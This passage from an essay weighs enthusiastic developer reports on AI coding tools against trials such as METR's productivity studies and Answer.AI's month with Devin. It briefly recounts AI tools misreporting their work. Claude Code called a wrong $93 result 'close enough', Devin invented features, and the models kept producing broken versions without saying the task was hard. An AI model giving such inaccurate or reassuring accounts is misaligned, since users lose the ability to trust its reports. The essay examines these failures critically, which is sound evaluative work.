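He had started these with Cursor and earlier models, and got some of the basic functions working after a lot of reading code and fixing it by hand, but then he got stuck. He got stuck again with Antigravity, Google's coding tool, running Gemini 3. With Claude Code and Opus 4.5, "suddenly everything started working", usually on the first or second try. He estimated the time saved at about ten minutes a day and said it was growing.

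This is decent evidence because the same person tried the same job with different tools. It isn't a controlled test, since he may have learned from the earlier failures, and he changed the model and the harness together, so he couldn't tell which one helped. He also admitted that the organizing and groundwork he was doing with Claude Code still lowered his observed output. Ten minutes a day is modest compared with what Wrigley called "agi for devs" the same month.

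The other project went badly. Mowshowitz wanted to rebuild Aikido, his old system for sports handicapping, which means estimating the chances of each result in order to bet. Claude Code did extremely well at finding and downloading the data, which used to take him a lot of work, and soon produced something that "kind of worked". Then enough things went wrong that he decided he couldn't simply vibe code it (describe what he wanted without reading the code closely), because betting is too competitive and small errors are too costly. He blamed himself for not supervising enough, and planned to find the old program and have Claude work from that.

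He connected this failure with a report by Noam Brown, who had spent his doctorate building poker programs. Brown used Codex and Claude Code to write software that analyzes poker hands. As a check, he asked Claude Code how much a player with $100 in the pot would lose by always folding. The answer is obviously $100, but the program gave $93, and Claude Code told him that was close enough. Brown knew it meant there was a bug. Mowshowitz concluded that people notice how far they can trust these tools when they work in detail on something they know well. Trying a tool is therefore a much better test when the user is an expert in the task, because a satisfied beginner may just not have found the errors.

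### Discounting praise, with invented numbers

Mowshowitz tells readers to adjust for Wrigley's enthusiasm but doesn't say by how much. The calculation below, which is not Mowshowitz's, shows what such a discount could look like, using only invented numbers.

Suppose that 25% of new releases are major advances and the rest are minor. Wrigley praises 95% of the major ones and 80% of the minor ones. He says that he is shocked after 50% of the major ones and 10% of the minor ones. Out of 400 releases, 100 would be major and 300 minor:

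| Wrigley's response | Major releases | Minor releases | Chance that the release is major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises it | 95 | 240 | 28% |
| Says he is shocked | 50 | 30 | 63% |
| Doesn't praise it | 5 | 60 | 8% |

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a response after a major release divided by the chance of seeing it after a minor one. For praise it is 95/80, or about 1.2. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 3 by 1.2 raises the chance of a major advance only from 25% to about 28%. For shock the ratio is 50/10, or 5, which raises the odds to 5 to 3 and the chance to about 63%.

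Readers learn little from Wrigley's praise, even if he means every word, because he praises most releases. For the same reason, a lukewarm post from him would be quite informative. With these numbers, it would lower the estimated chance of a major advance to about 8%.

The result for shock depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of minor releases shock Wrigley. If 40% did, his shock would raise the chance only to about 29%. He wrote that no model had ever shocked him as o1 pro did, which suggests that the true rate was low at the time. A year later he wrote that he couldn't believe Opus 4.5 was real and that he had laughed out loud at how good it was. If he now writes like that about most releases, readers should discount his shock nearly as much as his praise.

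## The case for distrusting such reports, and what tests have shown

Even readers who allow for Wrigley's temperament can be misled, because calmer people also post their best results and misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Researchers and developers have tested some of this since 2025. Their results mostly count against taking one person's report at face value, but give more support to the general claim that coding tools were improving fast.

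### Whether a good demonstration carries over to ordinary work

Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) wrote in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* that Twitter was full of enthusiasm for Devin, but that they could find few detailed accounts of people using it. Their team at Answer.AI, an AI research company, spent a month trying it on 20 real tasks.

The first two tasks went well. Devin moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention. Whitaker then used only his phone to have it build a tracker for the positions of Jupiter and Saturn. Over the month, the team counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results, so Devin succeeded at only one of the other 18 tasks. If the team had posted after only the first two, the post would have been glowing and honest. Wrigley's half-hour video was a similar first impression.

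Some of the failures wasted a lot of time. Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service didn't support, and made up features that would have allowed it. One team member spent several hours working through Devin's attempts to build another feature, then gave up and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes. The team couldn't predict which tasks would succeed, so they couldn't limit Devin to the ones it was good at.

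Twenty tasks is a small sample. Even if they had been a random sample of a programmer's work, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. They weren't random, and some involved Answer.AI's own tools, which Devin struggled with even when it had the documentation. The trial also doesn't refute Mowshowitz's conclusion from Wrigley's video, which was only that Devin was "for real".

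The observed success rate of 15% is close to the 13.86% that Cognition had reported on SWE-bench. That may be a coincidence, since the tasks were different. But someone who had ignored the videos and relied on the benchmark would have had about the right expectations, which is slight evidence against Mowshowitz's rule that you can only learn what a model is good for by using it.

The reports from early 2026 are more mixed. Noam Brown, whose poker program had the $93 bug, said Codex and Claude Code wrote all of the code and let him work much faster in a field he knew well. But after a dozen exchanges, neither could make the graphical interface he wanted. They kept producing broken versions, when he would have preferred to be told that the request was difficult. He doubted that many other people could have finished the program with these tools, because finding the mistakes took an expert.

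A LessWrong commenter got worse results using Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to build a note-taking app from scratch. The commenter first tried a detailed specification, a step-by-step plan and tests written in advance, then let the model decide how to proceed. Neither approach worked without a lot of guidance, and the commenter saw "basically no change since August".

Another user, who worked on a project with a million lines of code, replied that Opus 4.5 was a large improvement. The user said it had converted about 2,000 lines of tests from one framework to another in a third of the time the older Sonnet 4.5 took and with fewer bugs. The commenter accepted that models may be decent at rewriting existing code in another form, and the other user agreed that "can do anything" was overselling it. Much of the disagreement came from differences in the work they were doing, a detail that excited posts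 often leave out.

The models have improved a great deal since then, but high test scores still don't guarantee good ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are much harder than the ones Devin failed, such as collecting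 an author's 25 latest papers from Google Scholar. The gap now seems largest where work takes judgment and nobody can check the answer automatically.

### Whether developers can judge their own gains

METR tested this in a randomized trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

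The trial measured the percentage change in completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. The developers' forecasts imply that it would take 76 minutes with AI, and their impressions after the study imply 80. The measured result was 119. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off than the developers, forecasting about 61 and 62 minutes.

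The developers recorded their own times, so they presumably had a decent idea of how long each task took. They misjudged how long it would have taken the other way, which nobody could observe. They were also free to ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, yet they lost time with tools they had chosen to use and still believed had helped.

This is a serious problem for any post that says a tool has made its author much faster. But the setting was unusual. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had very high standards. The developers knew the projects extremely well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues said their result didn't show that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models wouldn't help in this one.

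One participant made a similar point in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. They had kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, and thought it would be a mistake to cite the result in another three months.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February, and they look quite different:

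| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the people and tasks AI would have helped most were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

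METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. People who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. But it concluded that developers were probably getting a bigger speedup than a year earlier, so the 19% slowdown shouldn't be quoted as if it described current tools.

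The refusals are also evidence, and they are more convincing than an enthusiastic post because the developers gave up $50 an hour. But they mainly show what developers believed, and developers in the first trial believed in a speedup that hadn't happened.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but by the median estimates, their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. For example, a researcher might use it to make a data dashboard in an hour instead of days, but have little need for the dashboard.

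METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In another case, it thought the agents were doing an impressive amount of work, though the quantity was more impressive than the value. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

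Simon Willison ran into the problem by accident. Willison (2025), *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, describes a weekend in which a preview of the model did most of the work on a large update to one of his software libraries. The preview expired on Sunday evening with a few jobs left, so he switched back to Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace".

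Willison still considered Opus 4.5 an excellent model, and six weeks later he called that November an inflection point. The two views are compatible if Sonnet could already have done the update. A user can see what a new model adds by giving it a task the old one couldn't do, and Willison admitted that he had run short of such tasks. Mowshowitz's browser tools were a better test in this respect, because he had twice got stuck on them with other tools.

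In November 2026, METR tried a more controlled version of Willison's comparison. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoided the refusals that spoiled the previous trial but meant the pilot didn't compare either model with working without AI. It also covered only one task with an easily measured result, the kind that suits current models best.

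### Whether many excited posts count as independent evidence

Hundreds of excited developers are less likely to be mistaken than one, but only if they formed their opinions separately. In the invented example of discounting Wrigley's praise, one post had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Ten independent posts like it would have a combined ratio of about 6, but ten that all repeated the same person would still have a combined ratio of only about 1.2.

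Early access is one reason to doubt that such reports are independent. Cognition at first let only a select group use Devin, and Husain and colleagues connect this with the "breathless tweets" that followed. A company can choose people who are likely to be impressed, and those people may also want access to the next product. Early access doesn't always produce praise, though. Willison had early access to Opus 4.5, and on launch day he published his rather deflating account of switching back.

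Commercial interest can also give many people the same bias. Wrigley sells lessons, others have invested in AI companies, and many startups depend on customers believing that agents work. Their posts can lean the same way without anyone coordinating or lying.

Audiences probably add to this, since "this changes everything" is more fun to share than "this saved me ten minutes". But enthusiasm can also make people less credible. Max Woolf, who had been skeptical of coding agents, complained that he couldn't call Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than slightly older models without sounding like an "AI hype booster". Willison quoted him in a collection of posts about the November change.

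The LessWrong commenter suggested a different selection effect, that people who get poor results may assume they are using the tool badly and so keep quiet. Wrigley's remark about a "skill-issue" may be right about many of them, but it would also tend to discourage them from reporting their failures.

Fowler quoted Willison to support his description of November 2025 as a turning point, so the two shouldn't count as independent accounts. He also quoted Adam Tornhill, who had stopped writing code by hand after almost four decades and now directed agents. Such a change in how someone works is harder to exaggerate than a first impression. Fowler and Wrigley both pointed to the Christmas break, which could have caused excitement among many people at once.

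Reports from former skeptics are the hardest to dismiss. Chris Ashworth, who runs a company that makes theater software, said he had checked on AI coding tools from time to time for two years and "thought it was garbage". Then he used Claude Code to build a polished lighting-design application in a few days. He would never have had time to write it otherwise, because its audience was three people. His praise is stronger evidence than Wrigley's because he had tried earlier tools and disliked them. Still, Willison chose these examples because they fitted his view of November, and a skeptic who tried again and was still unimpressed would have had less to write about.

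### What the enthusiasts got right

Readers can take a slogan like "agi for devs" to mean that the models have improved, that the writer has gained from them, and that other developers are adopting them. Each claim needs different evidence, and the evidence that the models have improved is the strongest.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025. METR added Opus 4.5 on 19 December, 25 days after its release. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours and Opus 4.6, from early 2026, at about 12 hours. METR has changed its set of tasks over this period, so the ratios are rough, but the increase is clear. Someone who believed Wrigley in early December would have been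 right about Opus 4.5 a couple of weeks before METR published its figure.

Progress has also sped up. METR earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis on LessWrong, puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it timed were new to them. A horizon of 4.9 hours therefore compares a model with someone closer to a new hire than to an experienced colleague, and it doesn't mean that the model can do half a day of any programmer's job. By May 2026, the best models had reached 16 hours, and METR considered measurements above that unreliable with the tasks it had. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

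In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that its main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He had expected such a result, but was surprised that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

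Forecasters in general also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

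Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. This supports enthusiasts in general, but gives less support to Wrigley's judgment about particular products.

Gains for one user may also not carry over to that user's team, so a developer could truthfully report getting more done while colleagues spent their time fixing the resulting problems. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still getting more done by May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output.

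AI use has also grown quickly, although it still accounted for a small share of work at the start of the year. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. In February, METR estimated that Claude Code was writing about 4% of the commits, or saved code changes, on GitHub. That share shows that people wanted the tool but not how much they gained from it, since the developers in METR's first trial had also chosen to use AI. Todd found no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had expected.
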